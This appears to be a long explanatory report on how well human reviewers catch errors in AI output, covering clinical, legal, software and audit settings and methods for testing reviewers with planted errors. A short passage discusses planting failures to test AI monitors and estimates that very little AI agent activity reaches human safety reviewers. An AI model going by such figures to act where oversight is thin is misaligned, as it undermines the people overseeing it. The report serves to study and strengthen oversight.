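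Human review can work much better. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes from speech, cites a study in which human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. One likely reason is that speech-recognition errors often look wrong on the page, as when a drug name becomes an ordinary word. A doctor checking notes of their own consultation can also compare them with what they remember the patient saying, while an auditor who wasn't at the board meetings has no such memory. Even so, *For the record* reports that omissions in clinical notes may be particularly hard to spot.

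Doctors' own accounts also suggest that many check carefully. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey that included 141 UK general practitioners who use ambient AI, 44% reported finding errors in 10% to 30% of the documentation. About 41% corrected nearly all of their notes, while 16% corrected a tenth or fewer. But doctors can report only the errors they found, so the survey can't show what share of errors they missed.

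Real clinics may differ from simulations in other ways. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared physicians' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot's help. A classifier could hardly distinguish the two sets, which is good evidence that physicians weren't simply copying the chatbot's assessments. The comparison doesn't show what they would have done with a wrong assessment.

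### Law students checking an AI assistant

The most encouraging experiment comes from law. When a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit, a court can give the plaintiff a default judgment, but staff must first check that the claim meets the legal requirements. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues built an assistant that checks seven requirements in debt collection cases (*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, 2026). For each one, it gives a recommendation with quotations or tables highlighted in the original files.

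After 80 minutes of training, 66 law students each reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case. Randomly selected students used an AI assistant, and none of its errors were planted. On average, students who used the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate in judging each requirement and took 12.8 seconds less than those without it. They caught most of its mistakes but accepted some on requirements that students without it judged correctly.

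The gains in finding defective cases are based on a small number of reviews. Of 11 reviews of cases that the court should have rejected outright, students caught the defect in 8 without the assistant and 9 with it. Of 18 reviews of cases in which the plaintiff had asked for too much, they caught it in 11 without the assistant and 17 with it. Over-rejection for the most serious defects fell from 18% to 9%, so the students weren't simply more suspicious.

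It probably helped that each question was narrow, such as whether the complaint gives the date of the last payment, and that the quotation that answered it was one click away. Worledge and colleagues cite earlier findings that free-form explanations increase reliance on wrong advice, while explanations that help people verify an answer can reduce it. A diagnosis or the completeness of a summary is harder to verify from a quotation.

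The experiment covers only one legal task, and its reviewers were students. Williams (2026) argues in *From Process to Evidence* that lawyers lack measurements of how often reviewers accept correct output and catch incorrect output, even though court rules depend on careful review. Studies of legal AI have focused on how often the tools fail.

A written duty to check AI output is not evidence of how often reviewers catch errors. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, which Williams discusses, a law firm's policy required independent verification of AI output, but a lawyer still filed invented material. A second qualified reader may also miss the errors. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes an appeal in which neither the lawyer who filed non-existent cases nor the trial court had caught them, and the court relied on them in its order.

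### When errors are rare

Half of the recommendations in Qazi's flawed group were wrong, as were four of Biro's 18 drafts. Real tools usually make fewer errors. *Flow-by-Flow* reports a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45% in AI-written clinical summaries. A reviewer who has just accepted fifty sound summaries has good reason to expect another and may read it less closely. Experiments could therefore overstate how many errors reviewers catch in everyday work. They could also understate it, because a doctor has more reason to be careful with a real patient than with a vignette.

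Even when an AI tool's error rate is low, an audit firm's reviewers need to catch a fairly large share of the errors. In the earlier example, 60 of the minutes tool's 2,000 drafts had a serious deficiency. If seniors caught 30% of these, about the same as Biro's physicians, they would reject 18 and accept 42. About 2.1% of the accepted drafts would then be deficient, about twice the firm's claimed limit of 1%. To stay within 1%, seniors would have to catch at least 41 of the 60, or 68%, even if they never rejected a good draft.

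### More work than people can review

These experiments gave people a fixed number of items and a reasonable amount of time. Outside the laboratory, even skilled reviewers may not have time to check the output.

The Los Angeles court that Worledge and colleagues worked with shows how this happens even without AI. It receives up to 30,000 requests for default judgment in debt cases a year, and its research attorneys spend an average of four minutes on each, checking more than a dozen requirements. Trained research assistants who followed written guidelines needed 14.1 minutes. At that pace, 30,000 requests would take about 7,000 hours instead of 2,000. The court granted all 92 requests in a random sample, although six had defects that should have prevented a judgment.

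Generative AI adds to the amount of work that people have to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of pull requests each engineer merged. A pull request is a proposed set of code changes, which colleagues normally review before merging. By April 2026, the company had roughly reached the target, and about 90% of pull requests were labelled as AI-authored.

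| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests, compared with early 2025 | 1 | 3.1 |
| Developers who review, compared with early 2025 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that a person approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

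For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were now 310. People reviewed more code than before, and the load per reviewer doubled, but the number of pull requests without any human review rose from about 11 of the 100 to about 99 of the 310. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while their approvals without comments roughly doubled. Reviewers with twice the work probably read less carefully, though an approval without comments may also follow a careful reading that found nothing wrong.

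Volume explains this better than excessive trust in AI, since people seem to review AI code carefully when they do review it. AI-labeled pull requests were no less likely to get a human review than others by the same author in the same month. They also received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to merge after the first review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

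He and colleagues studied a single company with unlimited AI budgets and an unusually strong push to use them. Open-source projects show a more mixed pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 2,135 code repositories from AI developers and other organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The rate for those with signs of AI was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when results were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors caused it. The review rate fell below 30% for contributors the paper calls "fleet operators". Their rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before AI agents were in use, so AI can't be the whole explanation. *On Autopilot?* (2026), another study of open-source work, found that most pull requests by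 people working with AI closed without any explicit review.

### What flat merge and revert rates show

He and colleagues looked for a decline in the quality of the company's code, which one might expect if reviewers were missing more errors, and found little sign of one. The share of pull requests merged fell from 91% to 85%, which they describe as essentially flat. The share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, declined slightly. Authors were also no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the next week or two.

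The merge rate provides almost no evidence of whether review works, because reviewers decide what gets merged. A team that approved everything would have a merge rate of 100%.

Reverts are better evidence, since they depend on what happens after the merge. If the unreviewed changes had regularly broken the product, developers would have had to undo more of them. He and colleagues reasonably treat the result as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But a revert also requires someone to notice the problem and choose to undo the change:

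revert rate = share of merged changes with a defect × share of those defects that someone notices and reverts

The revert rate can stay the same while defects increase. Suppose 4% of changes used to have a defect and developers reverted half of those, giving a revert rate of 2%. If 8% now have a defect and developers revert a quarter of those, the rate is still 2%. This could easily happen if people read less of the code. Some defects also stay hidden for months, especially omissions such as a missing security check. Developers often repair a fault with a new change instead of reverting the old one, and code that works but is hard to maintain doesn't show up in the revert rate.

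The same numbers are also consistent with a benign explanation. Automated reviewers may have caught the defects that people used to catch, though their reliability is a separate question. Or the human comments may have been mostly about style and design, so losing them let few defects through. To find out, the company could draw random samples of merged changes from before and after the mandate, including some that nobody reviewed. Experienced developers could then search them for defects, taking as long as they need.

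## Testing whether outputs are reviewable

A firm can test its reviewers by mixing outputs in which it has planted errors with outputs that experts have found to be sound, then counting how many of each kind the reviewers accept and reject. It can learn much more about its reviewers this way than from merge and revert rates.

Other industries already test people on cases with known answers. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes how the US Transportation Security Administration projects fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' live X-ray images. American clinical laboratories must process samples whose results are known but not disclosed to them, alongside real patients' samples. Pistillo and colleagues work at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation that has planted failures to test the AI monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI. They know of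 no published test of the people who review what those monitors flag.

### Setting up the test

Suppose the audit firm wants to know whether seniors review summaries of board minutes better if they also get a checklist of the year's loans, disputes and closures, which a colleague has compiled from lawyers' letters, bank letters and meeting agendas. The firm could run the test in six steps:

1. Draw real summaries at random from last season's work, all from one version of the tool. Summaries written for the test would probably be tidier.
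2. Have two specialists read each set of minutes and list the important matters before they see the summary. Each then decides whether the summary is deficient, and a third settles any disagreement.
3. Take some of the sound summaries and plant one serious error in each, covering all five kinds of deficiency. For an omission, for example, the testers delete both the sentence about the lawsuit and its citation.
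4. Give each summary to two seniors, chosen at random. One gets the summary and the cited passages, and the other also gets the checklist. Nobody sees the same minutes twice, because a senior who has already found the lawsuit would remember it.
5. Allow one hour per summary, with the same instructions for everyone.
6. Record whether the senior accepts, rejects or is uncertain, along with the reasons and the time taken.

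Limiting each summary to one error keeps the test closer to real work. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a similar design for scientific papers. Each paper has one clean copy and three altered copies with four errors each. Together, the altered copies include every combination of four error types and three severity levels once.

Identical instructions matter because a small change in wording can have a large effect. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), two AI reviewers found 12.1% of 145 errors with an ordinary prompt and 22.2% when told to verify the manuscript.

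The specialists' agreement also needs checking. Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid (2026), in *EnterpriseVal*, a framework for deciding whether a company should adopt a particular use of generative AI, require a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.6. This statistic compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

If each specialist calls 5% of summaries deficient, they would agree 90.5% of the time by chance (0.95² + 0.05²). Even 95% actual agreement would then give a kappa of only 0.47, so the firm would have to define "deficient" more clearly and start again.

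The recorded reasons show whether a reviewer rejected a summary because of the planted error. In *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026), an AI reviewer rejected 46 defective changes to scientific software, 44 of them for the planted defect. A reason can also reveal a real error that the specialists missed. The specialists should then correct the label without knowing which evidence the senior had.

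The second step takes the most time. If two specialists each spent eight hours on every set of minutes, 200 summaries would take 3,200 hours in total. The firm could reuse some of the 300 summaries that specialists checked for the assurance case. But seniors had already accepted all of those, so the test would probably underestimate over-rejection.

### Why the catch rate isn't enough

Besides the catch, miss and over-rejection rates, testers need the abstention rate, which is the share of outputs about which the reviewer stays uncertain. They should calculate it separately for deficient and acceptable outputs, because a senior who is uncertain about half of the deficient summaries but few of the sound ones is helping to identify the deficient ones, while a senior who is uncertain about half of both is just passing the work on.

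The astrophysics test shows why a catch rate means little without an over-rejection rate. The AI models caught between 31 and 46 of the 47 defects that reached them and wrongly rejected between 0 and 40 of the 69 sound changes. The model that caught the most defects also wrongly rejected the most sound changes. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, and the systems together caught 93. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, so an author who received all the systems' comments might have to read many wrong ones to find the 93 errors.

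Guo and colleagues therefore count a change in evidence as an improvement only if catch rises without more over-rejection, or over-rejection falls without less catch. Here are three invented results for the same group of seniors:

| Evidence | Catch | Over-rejection | Improvement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cited passages | 0.50 | 0.10 | – |
| Cited passages and automatic warnings | 0.70 | 0.30 | Unclear |
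| Cited passages and the checklist | 0.70 | 0.10 | Yes |

Seniors could reach a catch rate of 0.70 without any new evidence by rejecting a random 40% of the summaries they would otherwise have accepted, but over-rejection would then be 0.46. The warnings do better than that, so they contain some information. But if 5% of real summaries are deficient, the warnings lead to 10 more correct rejections and 190 more wrong ones per 1,000 summaries. The seniors haven't become better at telling good summaries from bad, though some firms might accept that trade-off.

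The comparison should also include review time. If seniors with the checklist have a higher catch rate but use the full hour, while the others stop after thirty minutes, the extra time may explain part of the difference.

If software chooses which outputs people review, the test must cover both the software's selection and the human review. For example, if a monitor passes 60% of deficient outputs to a person, who catches 70% of those, the combined catch rate is 42%. Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring this combined rate at AI companies. They estimate that less than 0.01% of AI agents' activity at these companies reaches a dedicated human safety reviewer.

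### A worked example

Suppose the test includes 40 seeded summaries and 160 clean ones. Seniors who see only the cited passages reject 28 of the seeded summaries and 16 of the clean ones, and accept all the others. Their catch rate is 28/40 = 0.70, their miss rate is 0.30 and their over-rejection rate is 16/160 = 0.10.

With only 40 seeded summaries, the true catch rate could be quite different. The Wilson interval is a standard range for a proportion p measured on n cases, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence:

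(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The interval is 55% to 82% for 28 out of 40, and 6% to 16% for 16 out of 160. In *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026), an audit accepted all 12 sound software packages, but the interval for its acceptance rate still ran from 76% to 100%.

The test also has limited power to compare two kinds of evidence. If seniors with the checklist caught 28 of 40 and those without it caught 20, a difference that large would arise about one time in ten even if the checklist had no effect.

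Several decisions by one senior give less information than the same number by different people, just as several years of one client's minutes did in the assurance case. If four seniors each reviewed ten seeded summaries, with a correlation of 0.2 between decisions by the same senior, the 40 decisions would give about as much information as 14 independent ones (40 / (1 + 9 × 0.2)). The interval for catch would widen to about 0.44 to 0.87. Having many seniors review a few summaries each is better.

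Repeating a test on the same cases can make a result look more certain than it is. In *We Fixed the Scorer First*, Kwon (2026) ran AI code reviewers three times on each of eight cases. One version found the planted defect in 22 of 24 runs and another in 14, a difference that looked statistically significant (p = 0.017). When Kwon treated the three runs of each case as related, the p-value rose to 0.0625. Kwon concludes that the study needed more cases, not more repetitions.

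To apply the result to real work, the firm needs one more number, the share d of real summaries that are deficient. With catch rate c and over-rejection rate o:

deficient share of accepted outputs = d(1 − c) / (d(1 − c) + (1 − d)(1 − o))

correct share of rejections = dc / (dc + (1 − d)o)

If 5% of real summaries are deficient, 1,000 summaries contain 50 deficient ones and 950 acceptable ones. Seniors reject 35 of the deficient summaries and accept 15. They also reject 95 of the acceptable ones and accept 855. So 15 of the 870 accepted summaries are deficient, or 1.7%, and 35 of the 130 rejections are correct, or 27%.

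| Real summaries that are deficient | Accepted summaries that are deficient | Rejections that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | 7% |
| 3% | 1.0% | 18% |
| 5% | 1.7% | 27% |
| 10% | 3.6% | 44% |
| 20% | 7.7% | 64% |

The last row matches the test, in which 40 of the 200 summaries were deficient. A firm that applied the test's figure, that 64% of its reviewers' rejections are correct, to everyday work would be badly wrong. *HALLMARK* (2026) gives a real example. If 2% of citations are invented, more than 19 out of 20 warnings from some AI citation checkers would be false alarms, even though some of those tools catch most of the invented citations.

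If some decisions are uncertain, the miss rate replaces 1 − c in the first formula, and the share of acceptable outputs that reviewers accept replaces 1 − o. Uncertainty about the catch rate also makes the deficient share among accepted summaries uncertain. At d = 5%, that share is 2.6% if the catch rate is 0.55 and 1.0% if it is 0.82.

The firm has to estimate d from a random sample of real drafts, and specialists' mistakes can distort the estimate. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) explains that false positives cause most of the distortion when what is being counted is rare. Suppose specialists recognise 90% of deficient summaries and wrongly mark 2% of good ones as deficient. If the true rate is 1%, they will report a rate of about 2.9%.

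### What EnterpriseVal adds

Ali and colleagues treat human review as part of the system being evaluated, so the same model with a different review procedure counts as a different system. They label which parts of their framework are proposals and which they tried in a pilot at an unnamed global bank:

| Measure | Definition | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer catch rate | Seeded defects that reviewers detect ÷ all seeded defects | Proposed |
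| False acceptance rate (the miss rate) | Defective outputs that reviewers accept ÷ all defective outputs | Proposed |
| Review burden | Reviewer minutes per completed task | Proposed |
| Residual error | Hallucination rate × (1 − catch rate) | Proposed |
| Net time reduction | 1 − (generation time + review time) ÷ manual time | Hours estimated, not timed |
| Hallucination rate | Factual sentences that the permitted sources don't support ÷ all sentences | Tried on credit memos |
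| Key-element capture | Required points that the output contains ÷ all required points | Tried on credit memos |

The bank's graders found hallucinations in 1.6% of sentences from Gemini 2.5 and 3.2% from Llama 4. Gemini captured 99% of the required points and Llama captured 96%. The pilot recorded no sample sizes or measures of agreement between graders, and the graders did not always work blind, so these figures are weak evidence of how the models would do elsewhere.

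For the time measure, staff estimated that seven of the bank's written procedures would take an average of 25.0 hours each to rewrite by hand, but 2.9 hours to finish from an AI draft. Nobody timed the work. Nobody graded the accuracy of the drafts either, so a draft that left out a regulatory step would still have counted as saving time.

Counting review time can greatly change the case for a tool. If a summary of the minutes takes ten hours to write by hand, six minutes to generate and one hour to review, the net reduction in time is 89%. If the reviewer reads all 240 pages, which takes eight hours, the reduction is 19%. These figures leave out the time spent replacing rejected summaries. In the worked example, seniors reject 13% of the summaries. If they then write those by hand, the average time per summary rises by 1.3 hours and the reduction falls from 89% to 76%. Most of that added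 time goes to replacing summaries that were fine.

Ali and colleagues include rework in a separate formula for a tool's annual value. As printed, that formula subtracts review time twice, once when calculating the time saved and again as a cost. Unlike the 1.7% above, their residual error is a share of all outputs rather than accepted ones, and it excludes omissions because it is calculated from the hallucination rate.

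They also propose setting two thresholds for each measure before anyone sees the results, then judging the tool by the pessimistic end of the interval. Suppose the audit firm requires a catch rate of at least 0.50 to use the tool at all and 0.70 to use it without extra controls. The seniors' catch rate of 0.70 appears to meet the higher threshold, but its interval starts at 0.55, so the firm should use the tool only with extra controls.

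Ali and colleagues plan to measure the catch rate by planting defects. They predict that it will be below 0.7 for fluent drafts with citations, and that it will fall as the tool's errors become rarer.

### Errors that look planted

If planted errors are easier to notice than real ones, the catch rate will be higher than it would be for real errors. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), human raters examined 50 contradictions that a language model had inserted into papers. They judged that 34% didn't fit the neighbouring sentences and 8% sounded obviously AI-generated.

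*Tampered ML* (2026) describes a useful check in which experts see the original and altered versions of an experiment's design side by side and choose the sounder one, without knowing which was altered. The testers then reveal the flaw, and the experts rate it valid, ambiguous or invalid. For the minutes, the firm could also ask someone who hasn't read them to guess which summaries contain planted errors. If that person does better than chance, the wording of the summaries is revealing which ones contain errors.

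Real errors are even better, and the firm can reuse the deficient summaries that specialists found in the second step. If 5% of drafts are deficient, the firm would need to check about 800 to collect 40.

The mix of errors can also be unrealistic. Suppose the 40 seeded summaries contained eight errors of each kind, and the 28 catches were distributed like this:

| Kind | Caught, out of 8 |
|---|---|
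| Inconsistency | 8 |
| Hallucination | 7 |
| Distortion | 6 |
| Faulty reasoning | 5 |
| Omission | 2 |

If 60% of real deficiencies are omissions and each other kind makes up 10%, the catch rate in everyday work would be 0.475 instead of 0.70 (0.6 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 3.25). The share of accepted summaries that are deficient would then rise from 1.7% to 3.0%. The firm should therefore report the catch rate for each kind and weight the results by how often each kind occurs in real drafts. The test also needs more omissions, because with only eight, the interval for their catch rate runs from 7% to 59%.

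The firm can also compare the catch rate in the test with records of real defects. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes recording whether people discover each real defect during review, after review or once the work is in use. If many serious errors surface after review despite a high catch rate in the test, the planted errors were probably too easy to find. These records will still omit defects that nobody discovers.

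### Reviewers who expect a test

Pistillo and colleagues warn that tests of this kind probably overstate real detection because people behave differently when they suspect a test. The share of planted errors also affects behaviour. In a field experiment reported in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people missed fewer positives and raised more false alarms when researchers increased the share of positive cases among the known-answer items from 20% to 50%. The worked example has the same problem, since 20% of its summaries are deficient, compared with 5% in real work.

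The best remedy is to plant errors in everyday work, as airports do. With 2,000 drafts a year, 40 summaries seeded with errors would make up 2% of what seniors see. Specialists could examine rejected drafts to estimate how often seniors reject sound ones. The software must withdraw each seeded summary as soon as the senior accepts or rejects it, so that a false statement never reaches a client's audit file.

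Staff should know that the firm plants errors, but not when. Knowing this may make them more careful, but if the firm keeps planting errors all year, that extra care becomes part of its normal review. The ICO's *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, similarly suggests that organisations using AI to make decisions about people could run "mystery shopping" exercises with deliberately misleading information to check that reviewers' input is meaningful.

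### Omissions and disputed answers

Omissions are hard for reviewers to catch and for testers to label. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026), 20 professionals looked for eight weaknesses planted in a plan and a report on the use of an AI tool at work. Five were visible in the text, and between 5 and 14 people noticed each one. The other three required comparing a claim with its evidence, and only 3, 0 and 0 people noticed them. One of the two that everybody missed was an omission. The report never mentioned that the analysis had found almost no relationship between the variables. In Litvak's test, the seven errors that no AI system caught were also all omissions.

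An omission can also remain in a "clean" summary because the specialists overlooked it. A senior who notices it and rejects the summary would then be marked wrong. Comparing the specialists' lists gives a rough idea of how much they missed. If one lists 20 matters, the other lists 18 and 15 appear on both, the lists contain 23 different matters and the estimated total is 20 × 18 / 15 = 24, which suggests that both specialists missed one. The estimate assumes that they overlook things independently, so it will be too low if both tend to miss the same things, such as an oddly worded threat. No known method reliably finds what every expert would overlook, although a lawsuit may eventually reveal it.

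When an output is a disputed professional judgement, the firm can test only its factual parts and report how many judgements it dropped because the specialists disagreed. Leaving out disputed judgements makes the test easier than real work, and there is no known way to calculate a true catch rate for them. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that their framework works only if experts can write a model answer, which is harder for open-ended advice.

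### When the model changes

Ali and colleagues treat any change to the model, the prompts or the review procedure as a reason to test again. A new model may make errors at a different rate and of different kinds. Suppose an update reduces the share of deficient summaries from 5% to 2%, but the remaining errors are subtler and seniors' catch rate falls from 0.70 to 0.40. The deficient share of accepted summaries then falls only from 1.7% to 1.3%.

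When the firm tests a new model, it can reuse the old minutes and the specialists' lists. It still has to generate new summaries, have specialists compare them with the lists, plant errors like those the new model makes, and give the summaries to seniors who haven't seen those minutes. If the supplier changes the model without warning, the firm may not know when its results stopped applying.

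## How much review a given use needs

A firm that has tested both its tool and its reviewers still has to decide how much review to require. For the board minutes, every auditor could read all 240 pages as well as the summary, spend an hour on the summary and its cited passages, or trust the tool without checking. On 30 March 2026, the FRC published what it describes as the first guidance from any audit regulator on generative and agentic AI (agentic systems carry out several steps with some autonomy). The guidance leaves the amount of review to each firm's professional judgement and explains what that judgement depends on. The law firm DAC Beachcroft notes that the guidance creates no new auditing standards.

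The FRC made one such decision about the guidance itself when it used an AI tool to convert the official PDF into a web page and published the result with a warning that nobody had checked it. In the web version, a dash is missing from the introduction, and a misspelt table heading is now spelt correctly. Publishing unchecked text is reasonable here because the official version is easy to find and the FRC tells readers not to rely on the copy, but it would be a poor decision if the web page were the only version.

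### Three risks to an audit

The FRC identifies three risks to audit quality from an AI tool. They could look like this for the minutes:

| Risk | Example | Would comparing the summary with the minutes reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Deficient output | The summary omits a customer's threat to sue. | Yes, if the auditor reads the relevant passage |
| Misuse of output | The auditor treats a sound summary of the minutes as a summary of everything the company did that year, and skips other work. | No, because the summary is right |
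| Non-compliant methodology | The firm's manual lets auditors rely on the summary for a conclusion that needs stronger evidence under auditing standards. | No, because the auditor is following the manual |

More review of outputs therefore addresses only part of the problem. The FRC recommends countering misuse with training, review by other members of the audit team, and tools that display the reasoning and sources behind an output. Clark, a commentator in *How helpful is FRC guidance on generative and agentic AI*, an article from the professional accountancy body ICAEW, considers misuse a particularly tricky risk for firms.

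The risk of a non-compliant methodology arises partly because AI changes the evidence. A tool can examine every item in a population where auditors traditionally test a sample, but it may reveal less about each item. A tool that skims 10,000 invoices might give weaker evidence about each one than an auditor gets from examining 60 in depth. The FRC doesn't require a new procedure to be exactly as persuasive as the one it replaces, as long as the firm doesn't overstate how persuasive it is and the whole audit still meets the standards.

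Deficient outputs can also come from how the language model is used. If an auditor asks for a summary of a long document without further instructions, the tool may shorten every part equally and lose the parts that matter. An auditor who uploads last year's memo as background may lead the tool to rely on facts that are no longer true. In a system with several steps, a small early error can grow as later steps build on it. An agent can also drift from its original goal if it repeatedly compresses its instructions to fit the context window.

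### Four groups of safeguards

The FRC sorts the safeguards against deficient output into four groups:

- System design and development. The firm can split a large task into smaller ones, have one model criticise another's work, or pass arithmetic to a calculator. It can also write fixed rules, such as one that blocks any output without citations.
- Certification. The firm tests the tool on ordinary cases, edge cases, varied cases and known weaknesses. It usually can't examine the data that a supplier used to train the model, so the tests of the output may carry more weight than they would for other software.
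- Staff education and governance. The firm teaches staff when to use the tool and how to review its work, and may restrict them to approved prompts.
- Human review and oversight. Review covers the final output, while oversight covers the steps of an agent along the way, for example by requiring a person's approval before it takes a certain action. A reviewer might list the risks in an audit themselves before comparing their list with one from the tool.

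Strong evidence from one group can justify doing less in another. If a tool performs consistently well in tests and staff know how to use it, the FRC accepts that "it may be appropriate for review activities to be less extensive". But if auditors write their own prompts, the firm learns less from its central tests about what each auditor will get, so more review may be appropriate.

The FRC gives no numbers for this trade, but a simple model shows how it works. Suppose the firm wants at most 1% of accepted summaries to have a serious deficiency, and its reviewers never reject a good summary. If a share d of the drafts is deficient, the reviewers' catch rate c has to satisfy:

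c ≥ 1 − 0.01(1 − d) / 0.99d

| Drafts that are deficient | Catch rate the reviewers need |
|---|---|
| 10% | 91% |
| 5% | 81% |
| 3% | 67% |
| 2% | 51% |
| 1% | 0% |

Halving the tool's error rate from 10% to 5% hardly reduces the review needed to meet this target, while halving it from 2% to 1% removes the need for review. A firm therefore can't relax its review much when a tool improves, unless the tool is already close to meeting the target without review. If reviewers catch only 30% of deficient drafts, about the same share as the physicians who edited AI-drafted messages, then no more than about 1.4% of drafts can be deficient before review if the firm is to meet the target.

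These are true rates, which the firm doesn't know, so it should use the pessimistic end of its estimates.

The FRC also allows a firm to tolerate more deficient outputs if the audit as a whole becomes safer. Suppose an existing procedure misses a certain kind of misstatement 20% of the time, while an AI-assisted one misses it 5% of the time when the output is sound and 60% of the time when the output is deficient. If 10% of outputs are deficient, the AI-assisted procedure misses 10.5% of such misstatements (0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 60%), about half as many as the existing one. It remains better until about 27% of outputs are deficient.

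### Why auditors read the minutes but not every contract

The FRC's two illustrations lead to very different amounts of review. Both concern a hypothetical firm.

The firm requires the auditor to check that the summary of the board minutes is complete and accurate by reading the minutes. The auditor must study the cited sections more closely if something in the summary conflicts with what they know about the company or affects their assessment of its risks. The firm recommends giving this work to someone on the team who understands the company.

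The other tool helps auditors test revenue. Auditors commonly select a sample of a client's contracts and check whether the company has recorded the revenue from them correctly. The tool chooses contracts in which an error is more likely. It works as follows:

1. The software splits the contracts into passages with stable identifiers.
2. A language model extracts wording that may indicate risk. Some indicators are clear once found, such as a refund clause or a contract longer than a set limit.
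3. Other indicators need judgement, such as whether the customer gains control of the goods over time. The model evaluates each of these with a separate prompt, and is supposed to ask a person when it is unsure.
4. A calculator combines the indicators into a risk score for each contract.
5. The auditor tests every contract that scores above a threshold.

The firm doesn't require anyone to check each contract's classification. The auditor only considers whether the selection as a whole fits their understanding of the company.

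Several kinds of evidence support this lighter review. The firm has tested each prompt separately and then the whole tool, on contracts from different sectors and with different terminology. It has included ambiguous contracts to see whether the model flags them for human review. Accounting specialists set the weight of each indicator based on their experience, and the firm compares the tool with other ways of choosing a risk-based sample. Auditors then examine the selected contracts in detail, and they may have other evidence about revenue.

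The two uses also differ in how much auditors would read without AI. The firm's auditors already had to review the board minutes, so dropping the full reading would remove a check. They were only testing a sample of the contracts, and most would have gone unread with or without AI. The contract tool can therefore miss some risky contracts and still improve on the old way of choosing which ones to test. A summary that replaced the full reading of the minutes would have to match an auditor's own review of all 240 pages.

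The contract tool's weak point is that nobody examines the contracts it wrongly leaves out, whereas detailed testing will expose those it wrongly selects. Suppose a refund clause scores 3 points, a long contract scores 2, and the auditor tests every contract that scores 5 or more. A long contract with a refund clause qualifies, but if the model overlooks the clause, the contract scores only 2 and isn't tested. The firm could lower the threshold to 2, but it would then have to test every long contract.

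The FRC's firm tells auditors to watch for signs of unexpected risk in the unselected contracts while they test the selected ones. This may expose a general problem with the tool, but is unlikely to reveal a single missed clause. The firm could add a stronger check by having auditors read a random sample of the unselected contracts. If they read 59 and found none that should have been selected, they could be 95% confident that the tool had wrongly left out no more than 5% of the unselected contracts.

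Findings like these should change how much review the firm requires:

| Finding | Sensible response |
|---|---|
| Auditors find several risky contracts in a random sample of the unselected ones. | Check contracts individually until the firm has found and fixed the cause. |
| A client calls refunds "service credits", a term that was missing from the tests. | Stop using the tool for this client, or test it on such contracts first. |
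| The audit team drops its other work on revenue. | Require stronger evidence from the tool or test more contracts, because its mistakes now matter more. |
| A summary tool leaves out nothing serious in several hundred tests of the current version, and other audit work would probably catch an omission. | Consider ending the full reading of the minutes. |

The FRC's firm considered the last possibility but rejected it for now. It doubted that current models were consistent enough, and it judged that having people read the minutes was a more efficient way to get the confidence it needed.

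### Should someone check every output?

One argument for checking every output is that the firm remains responsible for the work. According to PQ Magazine's *New innovative FRC guidance on audit and AI*, the FRC holds firms and "Responsible Individuals", the people who sign audit opinions, accountable for audit quality whatever technology they use. Even if an AI tool's summaries are accurate on average, that doesn't help a client whose summary omits a lawsuit. Reviewing in proportion to risk also requires the firm to know which outputs are risky, and a reader can't detect an omission from the output alone. The firm's tests can also go out of date when a supplier changes the model. Because a firm saves money whenever it classifies work as low-risk, it may do so too readily.

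Supporters of proportionate review can reply that attention is limited, and that a firm that admits it can't check everything can at least choose what to check. Requiring people to review everything doesn't give them more time to do it, and reviewers who are short of time may approve work they have barely read. At the software company that pushed its developers to use AI, a larger share of changes went unreviewed as the workload grew.

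Full re-reading can also remove most of the time the tool saves. In the earlier example, it reduced the saving from 89% to 19%. This is a strong objection if the tool was meant to save time, but a weaker one in the FRC's example, where the firm also wants auditors to concentrate on the most relevant parts of the minutes and notice things they might have missed. A summary can improve an audit without making it shorter, though an auditor who reads it first may then read the minutes less independently.

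Whether concentrating review catches more errors depends on how well the firm can predict them. Suppose it has 2,000 hours to review 2,000 summaries, 60 of which are deficient. A one-hour review catches half of the deficient summaries it covers, a full eight-hour reading catches 90%, and a 13-minute skim catches 20% (all figures are invented). If every summary gets one hour, reviewers catch 30 of the 60. For about the same total time, they could fully read the 200 summaries that look riskiest and skim the other 1,800:

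| Deficient summaries among the 200 | Deficient summaries caught in total |
|---|---|
| 6 (no better than chance) | 16 |
| 26 | 30 |
| 40 | 40 |

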